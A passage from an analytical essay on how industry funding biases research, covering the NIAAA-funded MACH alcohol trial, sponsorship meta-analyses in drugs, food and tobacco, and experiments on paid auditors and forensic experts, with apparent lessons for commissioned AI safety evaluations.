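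Mitchell and colleagues list 14 subjects that the companies discussed with the researchers, from sample size to how to communicate negative results. One executive suggested narrowing the age range. Carlsberg proposed sites in Russia, China and Denmark, and the trial later had a site in Copenhagen but none in Russia or China. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives "coproduced" a biased design. That may be too strong if it means that the companies wrote parts of the design, because the Copenhagen site is the only feature of the final plan that Mitchell and colleagues trace to a company's request. But in the emails, planners who needed the companies' money did explain, before the companies committed themselves, why the trial was unlikely to embarrass them.

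### Why NIH stopped it, and what the investigators replied

Enrolment began on 5 February 2018. In March the New York Times reported that NIAAA had courted the industry, and NIH's director, Francis Collins, ordered an investigation. NIH suspended enrolment in May, after 105 people had joined. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew its money in June, saying the controversy threatened the study's credibility (KFF Health News, *Beer Giant Pulls Funding Pledge For NIH Study Following Controversy*). A week later an NIH advisory council voted unanimously to end the trial, and Collins agreed.

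The investigators objected to the early and frequent contact with industry, the steering of the grant towards a preselected scientist, and a design that might not detect harm. Two outside reviewers whom NIH recruited for the investigation concluded that the study should not have gone ahead as designed, regardless of its funding.

Mukamal defended the trial on behalf of its investigators in a statement published by Healio. Mukamal said that three external scientific panels and ten ethics boards had approved the plan, and that no single trial can answer every question. The plan included methods for recording heart failure and cancer, although they were not main outcomes. Mukamal also said that private sponsors had given no input into the design and had not been in contact with study staff about the trial since it began.

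The approvals carry some weight. The panels that passed the plan may not have known about the industry contacts, but the two reviewers who rejected it were working during a scandal, which could also have affected their judgement. The claim about contact since the trial began is compatible with the emails, which end three years before that. The claim of no input is harder to reconcile with them, unless "input" means only suggestions that the researchers adopted. Rabin also reports that Mukamal told the Times in 2017 that he had "literally no contact with the alcohol industry" during the planning, which the call notes contradict.

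*Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?* offers a different defence, arguing that it would be too simple to treat the affair as one more case of companies buying science. NIAAA had publicly favoured the protective effect since at least 1992, and its staff wanted a randomised trial because observational studies had not settled the dispute. I find this persuasive about NIAAA's motives, but it does not justify the process.

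The companies did not need to change anyone's mind, because they were backing people who already expected to find a benefit.

### What a declaration leaves out

The public registry listed NIAAA as the MACH trial's only sponsor. The foundation's website named the five companies, but the registry and the trial's own website did not. The cover of the protocol, *Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15)* (Mukamal, 2017), also lists only NIAAA as the funder.

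Smaller grants often reach researchers through intermediaries too. Alcohol companies have funded research through the Alcoholic Beverage Medical Research Foundation (ABMRF) in the US and the European Research Advisory Board (ERAB). Food and drink companies support a similar body, ILSI Europe, the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute. A reader who sees "ERAB" or "ILSI Europe" in a declaration has to find out who funds that body to recognise an industry tie.

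Golder, Garry and McCambridge (2020), in *Declared funding and authorship by alcohol industry actors in the scientific literature*, searched a large database for publications with declared industry support or industry authors. Of 916 health publications that declared support from an industry body rather than a company, ABMRF had supported 397 and ERAB 223. Addiction was the most common subject, though these bodies' names are less familiar than Carlsberg's. The Carlsberg Foundation accounted for 84% of all declarations that named a company, and physics journals were among the most frequent outlets for company-supported work, so the Carlsberg name appears on a good deal of research unrelated to drinking.

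An intermediary can also protect researchers if independent scientists award its grants and the companies have no say. But a declaration names only the intermediary, so readers can't tell whether donors chose the project, as the MACH donors did, or paid into a general fund.

Automated searches of declarations miss still more. Golder and colleagues tested their search on ten papers whose authors had known industry connections, and it found five. Three of the others disclosed the connection in a conflict-of-interest statement that the database had not recorded as funding. One had no funding information, and one gave only an acronym that the search had excluded.

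### Two public reviews with different answers

The US government revises its dietary guidelines every five years, and it commissioned two alcohol reviews for the 2025–2030 edition. In April 2022 the Biden administration authorised a federal committee on underage drinking to run the Alcohol Intake and Health Study. That December, Congress set aside $1.3 million for a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and required a balanced panel free of conflicts of interest.

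The National Academies' *Review of Evidence on Alcohol and Health* (2025) concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinkers have a lower risk of death from any cause than people who have never drunk. Across eight studies, the risk was 16% lower. The panel excluded studies that mixed former drinkers with lifelong abstainers, so people who quit drinking because of illness cannot explain the result, but other differences between the groups could. The review also concluded with moderate certainty that moderate drinking raises the risk of breast cancer, by about 10%.

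The Alcohol Intake and Health Study found no overall protection at any level of drinking. It estimated the lifetime risk of dying from a cause attributable to alcohol at 1 in 1,000 at one drink a day and 1 in 25 at two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Health risks of alcohol accelerate after one drink a day, study finds* (2026). It did find a lower risk of stroke at one drink a day, and of diabetes in women.

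The two reviews counted different deaths. Suppose alcohol kills one person in a group of 1,000 moderate drinkers. The drinkers are also richer and exercise more than 1,000 abstainers, so 90 of them die from other causes, compared with 100 of the abstainers. A review of all deaths would count 91 among the drinkers and 100 among the abstainers, and report a 9% lower risk for the drinkers. A review of only the deaths caused by alcohol would report one extra death among the drinkers. The second method avoids crediting alcohol with the benefits of money and exercise, but it depends on experts judging correctly which diseases alcohol causes or prevents. Ned Calonge, who led the National Academies panel, stood by its conclusions and said that modelling studies have their own potential biases.

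### Disputes over the panels and the results

The National Academies first named Mukamal and Rimm to their panel, but dropped both after a public outcry over the researchers' industry funding (Consumer Federation of America, 2024). The Academies then turned to a colleague with a similar background, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Diet Panel Adds Another Researcher With Alcohol Industry Ties* (2024).

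The House Oversight Committee (2026), under Republican leadership, called all six members of the Alcohol Intake and Health Study's panel anti-alcohol advocates who had already published research linking alcohol to harm. An industry coalition complained in WSWA's *New U.S. Alcohol Report Tainted by Bias, Conflicts* (2025) that several members had affiliations with anti-alcohol groups. Robert Vincent, the official who commissioned the study, said the government had vetted the researchers thoroughly for conflicts of interest.

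Having published evidence of harm is not a financial tie, and almost any qualified expert will have published something on one side or the other. Still, picking scientists with known views can influence the answer, whether they criticise alcohol or defend it. Jürgen Rehm, from the network with the most reviews finding no heart benefit, co-wrote the published study.

The guidelines that the Trump administration issued in January 2026 advised Americans to drink less but dropped the old daily limits of two drinks for men and one for women. The advice to drink less fits the Alcohol Intake and Health Study better than the National Academies review, which found similar death rates at higher and lower levels of moderate drinking. Dropping the limits suited the industry, which Vincent says had objected to lowering the men's limit to one drink.

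The government released a draft of the Alcohol Intake and Health Study in January 2025 but did not publish the final version. The researchers published it themselves in a journal in June 2026, with additional authors, analysis and policy recommendations. Ungar and Swenson (2026) report in *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol* that Vincent, who had lost his job in a wider round of layoffs, said officials had asked him to "kill the study". The health department denied sidelining the study and said officials had reviewed it alongside the other evidence. The House committee accused the Biden administration of withholding documents about the study from Congress.

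Vincent's account is one side of a political dispute, and the timing of the layoff does not prove its cause. But public funding did not protect either review from pressure. Companies, legislators and officials fought over who sat on the panels and what the government did with the panels' findings.

### Routes of influence

Industry can influence research before anyone proposes a study. In 2014 NIAAA's director, George Koob, wrote to an executive at a spirits trade association about research linking alcohol advertising to underage drinking, and promised, "This will NOT happen again". The Scientist's *NIH turned down investigators who provoked ire from alcohol industry* describes the exchange as a pledge not to fund such work.

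| Route | What the records document | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | NIAAA sought money for a trial of alcohol's benefits, while its director promised not to repeat research on advertising | Officials |
| Choice of researcher | NIAAA steered the MACH grant to a preselected scientist; critics disputed the membership of both review panels | Officials and the National Academies |
| Design | Companies questioned the MACH plan and suggested changes before pledging money | Companies, officials and researchers |
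| Outcomes | MACH's main outcomes left out cancer and heart failure | Researchers, with NIAAA's support |
| Publication | The MACH registry entry omitted the companies; the government did not publish the final Alcohol Intake and Health Study | Trial organisers; health officials |
| Use | NIAAA's business plan told companies that they could use the published data for whatever claims they chose; the guidelines omitted a daily limit | NIAAA staff; guideline officials |

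Companies rarely had to give instructions. Most of the documented steps came from officials and researchers who wanted industry money or already agreed with the industry.

The records cannot show whether funding distorts a result after the data are collected, because MACH ended before it had any findings. They also do not show how researchers analyse data or word a conclusion with a sponsor in mind. Researchers may never mention in an email their loyalty to a past funder or their hope of another grant.

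These records also cannot show how common such conduct is. Undark's *A Major Industry-Funded Alcohol Study Was Compromised* (2018) argues that conflicts like these are probably not rare and that the MACH researchers happened to get caught. That is plausible, but one exposed case is not enough to estimate a rate. Journalists could obtain NIAAA's emails because it is a public agency, but they may have no records to request when a company gives a grant to a private university. None of the published emails concerns the writing of the 14 industry-linked reviews.

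## Pooled comparisons from drugs, tobacco and food

In Golder and McCambridge's alcohol comparison, industry-linked reviews were about 1.8 times as likely as the others to find a benefit, but there were only 14 of them. Researchers have made the same kind of comparison for drugs, tobacco and food, sometimes with thousands of studies, so we can check whether 1.8 is unusual.

Some of these comparisons sort studies by their results and others by their conclusions. Results are the numbers a study reports, and conclusions are what its authors say those numbers mean. If 52 of 100 patients improve on a new drug and 50 of 100 on the old one, one team might conclude that the new drug is a promising option and another that it has no clear advantage.

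### Drug and device studies

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review from the health-evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the second ratio, if half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would.

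Findings about harm are the nearest equivalent to an AI safety evaluation, but the evidence on them is the weakest. Only four papers compared these findings between sponsored and unsponsored studies. Sponsored studies were 1.37 times as likely to report favourable findings, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could be much more likely to do so or noticeably less likely.

The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Sponsored studies can even report smaller benefits but draw favourable conclusions more often. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew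 conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

### Reviews by people with financial ties

The closest match to the alcohol work is a 2019 Cochrane review by Camilla Hansen and colleagues, *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*. They found ten studies, covering 1,010 systematic reviews of drugs and devices, that compared reviews with and without financial ties to the manufacturers. Reviews with ties were 1.98 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (95% CI 1.26 to 3.11, from 411 reviews). The alcohol ratio of 1.8 is similar, so it is not unusual for reviews.

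The reviews' results did not differ in the way their conclusions did. In the one study that counted statistically favourable results, covering 124 reviews, those with ties had slightly fewer (ratio 0.84, interval 0.62 to 1.14). Hansen says in Cochrane's *Featured Review* that there isn't enough data to decide whether ties change the wording of reviews but not their numbers. Eight of the ten studies were at high risk of confounding, meaning that reviews with ties may have differed from the rest in other relevant ways. Two studies that matched similar reviews still found the gap in conclusions.

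A later review of 21 studies, summarised in the NHS's *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, covered guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and non-systematic reviews. Financial ties were associated with favourable recommendations, with a ratio of only 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44). Confounding limits this finding too, and its interval overlaps with the one for systematic reviews. Still, the result does not support the idea that financial ties have more influence in formats that give authors more freedom, such as opinion pieces, than in systematic reviews.

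Reviewers' conclusions can also vary with their profession, not only with their financial interests. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that six of eight conclusions whose authors declared a financial interest favoured screening, compared with ten of 32 whose authors declared none. Clinicians favoured screening in 12 of 19 conclusions and public health researchers in 13 of 40, a gap of 31 percentage points, compared with 44 for financial interest.

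### Sugary drinks, sweeteners and meat

In food research, the gap between the findings of industry-linked and other work has been very large in some comparisons and weak in others. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. The reviews reached 18 conclusions, because one differed for adults and children. Two researchers classified the conclusions without knowing who had funded the reviews. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with food-industry ties held that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the other 12, a ratio of 5.0 (confidence interval 1.3 to 19.3).

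Food companies paid for four of the six reviews with industry ties. Three of those four stated that the company had no role in selecting or interpreting studies, but at least two of the three reached the conclusion that suited the company.

Unlike the dispute about alcohol, this one is nearly settled. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues point to the two largest and best randomised trials in children, which support a link with weight gain. That suggests the reviews with ties were wrong. But the last of those reviews came out in 2009, before some of the contrary evidence, so an author who called the evidence insufficient may have been right at the time. Adjusting for publication year left the ratio almost unchanged, though 18 conclusions are too few for the adjustment to be very informative.

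Dean Schillinger and colleagues later counted trials as well as reviews, and included diabetes. According to slides published by the National Academies, 25 of 26 studies with industry ties found no association, compared with one of 34 without. The ratio of these proportions is 32.7, with an interval from 4.7 to 226.

Artificial sweeteners allow a sharper test because sugar and sweetener companies want opposite answers. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, compared 31 reviews of sweetened diet drinks and weight. All four reviews funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by competitors (sugar or water companies) reached unfavourable ones. Fifteen of the remaining 23 reviews were favourable. Eight funded reviews are very few, but their conclusions matched their sponsors' interests, which makes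 it hard to argue that industry merely funds optimistic researchers. Companies could still have achieved this by choosing researchers who already agreed with them.

The same study shows how much coding matters. Favourable results were 17 times as common in sweetener-funded reviews (three of four) as in reviews without industry funding (one of 23), but favourable conclusions were only 1.5 times as common. Mandrioli and colleagues coded mixed results as unfavourable but inconclusive conclusions as favourable, which probably explains much of the difference. When they sorted reviews by the authors' ties instead of by funding, 18 of 22 reviews with ties had favourable conclusions, compared with one of nine without. The original paper misprinted the latter figure as four of nine, and *Correction* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2020) fixed it.

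The broadest food comparison found a much smaller difference. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies and found that sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable conclusions, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). Two other reports found no link between sponsorship and whether results were statistically significant.

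The nutrition estimate of 1.31 is almost the same as the 1.34 for drugs but less precise, so it isn't evidence that food industry funding is harmless. A null result on infant formula is also imprecise. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covered 67 trials of formula with added bacteria or fibres, and found no significant association between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 32 of 40 industry-sponsored trials (80%) and seven of 11 with other declared funding (64%). The ratio is 1.26, but 11 independent trials are far too few to distinguish that from no effect.

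In the newest food comparison, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026) examined 500 studies of meat and health. Of the 63 funded by the industry, 47 (75%) were favourable to meat, compared with 10% of independently funded studies. The odds ratio for a favourable conclusion was 16.4 (7.5 to 35.8) for studies with any industry tie.

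The studies covered different questions, however, ranging from cancer to nutritional value. A trade association that pays for a study of the protein in beef will get a favourable answer that is also correct. Teimouri and colleagues adjusted for study design and quality, but this does not account for differences in the questions studied, so part of the gap may come from which questions the industry paid for.

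### Why tobacco is a poor guide

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 reviews of passive smoking published from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that, in these reviews, authors with tobacco affiliations were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful.

The 88 is an odds ratio, which most readers will take for a ratio of probabilities. Of the 31 tobacco-linked reviews, 29 (94%) found no harm, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). The odds of finding no harm are 29 to 2 for the tobacco-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, and their ratio is 94, close to the published figure. The ratio of the percentages is about 7, with a confidence interval from roughly 4 to 13.

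Even 7 is too high a starting point for another field. According to a European Environment Agency account, expanded from an article by Bero, the tobacco industry's main aim was to create controversy about the risks of its products. From the early 1950s to the 1990s, tobacco companies funded research that supported them, suppressed or attacked research that didn't, and tried to change the standards for scientific research. Very few of the 106 reviews were systematic, so their methods did little to constrain their conclusions.

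*Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* examines a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed, and makes an argument that applies beyond tobacco. It argues that the industry pays for work in order to get favourable messages into print, so the funding is not justified by academic authors keeping the right to publish and to approve the final text, as its defenders claim.

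### What risk-of-bias tools miss

For drug trials, checking a sponsored study's methods is mostly no substitute for considering who funded it. The 2017 Cochrane review found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the next assignment from staff, followed patients up or reported the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps people from knowing who gets which treatment (ratio 1.25, interval 1.05 to 1.50).

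In nutrition, five reports compared study quality and none found an association with sponsorship. In Hansen's 2019 Cochrane review, however, systematic reviews with financial ties tended to score worse, with ratios from 1.00 to 1.83 across 11 measures of quality. A checklist may therefore catch some problems in reviews that it would miss in trials.

*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, whose author has submitted papers that declared industry links, draws the opposite lesson from studies that pass quality checklists. It argues that, short of fraud, if funding corrupted a study, the effect should be visible in the protocol, design and analyses. If no effect is visible there and the conclusions fairly reflect the results, "funding bias" has no clear meaning for that study. This standard is fair for a single paper, but several causes of a sponsorship effect can leave every published paper looking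 sound.

A sponsor can influence a trial's result through the choice of comparator, the treatment that a new drug is tested against. Suppose the old drug helps 50 patients in 100 at full dose and 40 at half dose, and the new drug helps 45. A company that tests its drug against the half dose will report an improvement. Even if the trial is perfectly randomised and blinded, an ordinary risk-of-bias tool does not cover whether the dose was fair. Mandrioli and colleagues cite research on industry-funded trials that compared one statin with another, in which the results favoured whichever statin the sponsor made.

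Selective publication leaves no trace in the published studies. If a company runs 40 sound trials of a useless drug, chance alone will make about one of them look convincingly favourable. If the company publishes only that one, readers will see a sound trial with a false result. Public registration of trials is meant to reveal that the other 39 took place.

A study's assumptions can also produce a favourable result. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* compared economic studies, which have to assume prices and future benefits. All 54 industry-sponsored studies were favourable, against 22 of the other 35. Nearly all of the disagreement concerned people who did not yet have heart disease, where the answer was most open to argument. Only eight of the 19 non-sponsored studies of this group were favourable, compared with 14 of the 16 that looked at patients who already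 had heart disease.

The hardest cause to rule out is that companies may pay for studies they expect to succeed, which involves no distortion of the results. Food Politics observes that food companies are rarely interested in research that risks an unfavourable result. Suppose public funders test 100 drugs and 50 work, while companies drop their weaker candidates early, test 100 drugs, and 65 work. All the trials are honest and accurate, but the companies' success rate is 1.3 times as high, about the size of the gap in the Cochrane review. In Medical Xpress's *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Bero, the Cochrane review's senior author, said the review provided "definitive evidence" of bias from industry funding. That goes too far, because the companies' choice of which drugs to test could produce a similar gap.

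### Trials of the same treatment

A better comparison is between trials of the same treatment for the same condition, with and without commercial funding. If commercially funded trials have more favourable results only because companies pick better drugs, the two sets should agree. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others, so a value below 1 means the commercial trials reported larger benefits.

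The overall figure was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), not a statistically significant difference. Lundh, who led the 2017 Cochrane review, also worked on this one, so the null result did not come from defenders of industry.

The eight studies sorted trials in two ways, and the distinction matters for AI evaluators. Some sorted them only by whether they had commercial funding, and these gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), with no sign of exaggeration. Others sorted them by whether the funder could influence the design, analysis or reporting, and these gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). At that ratio, if independent trials found that a drug cut the odds of a heart attack by 20%, trials at risk of funder influence would report a cut of about 30%.

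The contrast is between different sets of studies, and Nejstgaard and colleagues say it needs confirmation. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project that has assembled 4,936 trials. Its preliminary estimate for commercial funding, from about a fifth of the data, is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). If the full analysis gives a similar result, funding would matter even without sorting trials by the funder's influence, although by much less than the tobacco or sugar figures suggest.

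In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. A sole funder has more control, which could explain the difference, but companies may also prefer to pay alone for the trials they feel surest about.

### What size of effect to expect in a new field

The drug, nutrition and guideline comparisons all give ratios of about 1.3, and systematic reviews with financial ties give about 2. For a field without its own evidence, 1.3 is a reasonable first guess, though no effect and a doubling are both plausible. If funding caused the whole difference, it would account for nearly a quarter of the favourable conclusions in funded work at a ratio of 1.3, and half at a ratio of 2.

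The higher ratios are partly due to arithmetic, because the ratio can be larger when independent researchers reach the favourable conclusion less often. If they reach it half the time, funded researchers can reach it at most twice as often.

| Work compared | Favourable, with industry funding or ties | Favourable, comparison group | Ratio | Highest ratio possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking reviews | 94% | 13% | 7.0 | 7.5 |
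| Meat studies, by funding | 75% | 10% | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| Sugary drink reviews | 83% | 17% | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Economic studies of statins | 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Infant formula trials | 80% | 64% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Animal studies of statins | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A small ratio can therefore accompany a serious loss of warnings. Suppose 80% of independent safety evaluations and 95% of commissioned ones find that a model's risk is low. The ratio is only 1.19, less than in the drug studies, but the share of evaluations that find a higher risk is 5% instead of 20%.

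## Experiments on whether assessors favour whoever pays them

Drug and food companies choose what to study, so part of the gap between the results of sponsored and independent studies may come from companies backing products that were likely to do well anyway. Researchers can rule out that explanation by giving different assessors the same thing to judge, or by assigning assessors to clients at random. Studies of pollution auditors and forensic psychologists have done this, and a change in how one credit rating agency charged for its work created nearly the same conditions. These assessors also resemble AI evaluators more than alcohol reviewers do, because they judge a single factory, offender or bond for a client who cares about the result.

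### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and reports to both the factory and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Under the rules, auditors can lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But the board thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

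*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the board. The researchers took all 473 factories that needed such an audit in two industrial regions and randomly moved about half to a new system.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
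| Who pays | The factory | A central pool |
| Fee | Negotiated, averaging about 24,000 rupees | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-check readings at a sample of ordinary factories, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems. At the ordinary factories, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 56% were. At the reformed factories, auditors reported about 67% and the colleges found about 62%. False reports of compliance therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 29%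 of readings to 5%.

Auditors at ordinary factories often falsely reported airborne particle levels just below the legal limit. Of their readings, 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the re-checks fell in that band, and 59% were over the limit. If factories had simply cleaned up only as much as the law required, the re-checks would have clustered in the same band. At reformed factories, 39% of auditors' readings were still in the band, compared with 14% of re-checks, so the reform did not end false reporting.

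The re-checks also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure, even at a factory with nothing to hide. Some of the distortion therefore came from auditors skimping on work rather than from loyalty to the client, although most clients would have welcomed the result. Evaluators who skimp on eliciting an AI model's capabilities can similarly favour its developer.

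Advance notice of audits probably doesn't explain the gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the re-checkers came unannounced, so factories could have run more cleanly on audit days. But the gap nearly disappeared at the reformed factories, which also knew when their auditors were coming.

The same audit firms also reported differently under the two systems, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both, and within a firm, readings from reformed factories were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Far fewer readings had a matching re-check. Among those, the difference within firms was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

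Factories responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with reformed audits than at those with ordinary ones, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the board rarely cut off a factory's electricity or threatened to close it unless its pollution was far over the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1% roughly halves it.

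### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, so the reformed factories got all the changes together. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the whole package, but not of any single change. Even the effect of changing the payer can't be separated from that of the fee, which was nearly twice the usual average.

They also expected some of the changes to fail if made on their own. If a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, auditors known for leniency would still get work. If the fee rose but nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee were still too low to cover the cost of measuring.

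Two comparisons outside the randomised design help to separate the effects. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at reformed factories jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so a general pay rise cannot explain the jump. But these auditors had reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, when nobody had specified a penalty for inaccuracy, so the bonus was not the only cause.

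The other comparison is among the ordinary factories, which still chose and paid their auditors. In this group, auditors reported more accurately when their clients had recently had a re-check. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If the finding holds, the risk of exposure improves reporting even when the client pays the auditor.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

In American courts, each side can hire its own experts, whose opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that studies of real cases cannot explain why, because they are not true experiments. Lawyers may simply hire experts who already favour their side.

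In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random instead of letting lawyers choose them. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led each to believe, falsely, that they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers recruited experienced practitioners by offering a two-day workshop on the tests used in the study in exchange for agreeing to do the paid work.

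Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

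The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the experts scored each of four offenders on two instruments, and that the bias was much larger on the more subjective one, the PCL-R. The PCL-R rates psychopathic traits and depends heavily on clinical judgement. The other instrument, the Static-99R, is more structured and estimates how likely a male sexual offender is to reoffend.

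For three of the four offenders, the PCL-R scores clearly favoured the side that the experts believed had hired them. In those three cases, more than a quarter of the pairs of opposing experts differed by over six points in the expected direction, according to a summary of the study in RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

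These figures measure the gap between the prosecution's experts and the defence's, not how far either group is from a neutral score. If both groups lean equally far from neutral, each accounts for half the gap, or at most about 0.4 standard deviations. A commissioned AI evaluation usually has one client and no opposing side, so half the gap is a better guide than the whole gap to how far that client might sway an assessor.

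### Room for judgement

A structured instrument such as the Static-99R limits how far a score can move, but experts still decide how to present it. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts about how they report its results. Experts who usually worked for the defence favoured figures that convey low risk, such as the five-year reoffending rate, while those who usually worked for the prosecution favoured figures that convey high risk, such as the ten-year rate. Both rates can be correct for the same offender. Each side may seek out experts who already have these habits, so the survey does not show that being hired caused them.

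In a newer experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 people a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them, at random, that the defence, a party supporting the prosecution, or the court had engaged them. The groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly, but people on the defence side gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation than people on the prosecution side did.

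Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with several competing explanations in a table. This had no significant effect on their ratings or on how they selected evidence. Earlier experiments had also found little or no benefit from asking assessors to consider alternative explanations, and in one of them the researchers failed to produce any allegiance.

Otzipka and Volbert's result is weaker evidence about working experts than the 2013 study. More than half the participants were students, and only ten were certified specialists in legal psychology. The researchers had planned to recruit at least 206 people but could not find enough who knew the field, so they could easily have missed a small difference in the ratings.

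The forensic studies suggest that bias grows when assessors have more freedom to interpret, but the Gujarat experiment shows that it can also be large when they have very little. There is a standard procedure for measuring particles in boiler fumes, yet the auditors' reports still hid most of the excess. A precise test protects against bias only if someone checks that the assessor carries it out.

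### Whether bias needs bad faith

At least some of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their reports were false, because they reported three visits' worth of readings without taking measurements. The forensic experts had no such obvious reason to see themselves as dishonest. Murrie said in Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that people talk about hired guns, "but nobody thinks they're the hired gun, right?" He also said in Medical Xpress' *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) that most people in the field do try to be objective.

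That is Murrie's interpretation, and a difference in scores alone can't show whether the bias was unconscious or deliberate. Unconscious bias is still the more plausible explanation for experienced professionals whose scores shifted most where the instrument required the most judgement. Otzipka and Volbert list other mechanisms that don't require an intention to mislead, such as feeling part of the client's team and tending to notice evidence that fits the client's case. They add that experts often depend financially on the side that hires them.

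Assessors can favour the side they are on even when it does not pay them. Otzipka and Volbert gave their participants a voucher worth €5 or €7, or course credit. The amount did not depend on which side the participants were on, yet they still weighed the evidence in that side's favour. An evaluator who refuses a developer's fee may therefore still come to see the work from the developer's point of view.

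Some psychologists and management scholars have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to stay impartial. The Gujarat result counts against the strongest version of this view, since the same firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed. But random assignment also weakened the firms' ties to the factories, so the experiment did not test whether incentives can overcome a close relationship.

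### Bond ratings before and after 1974

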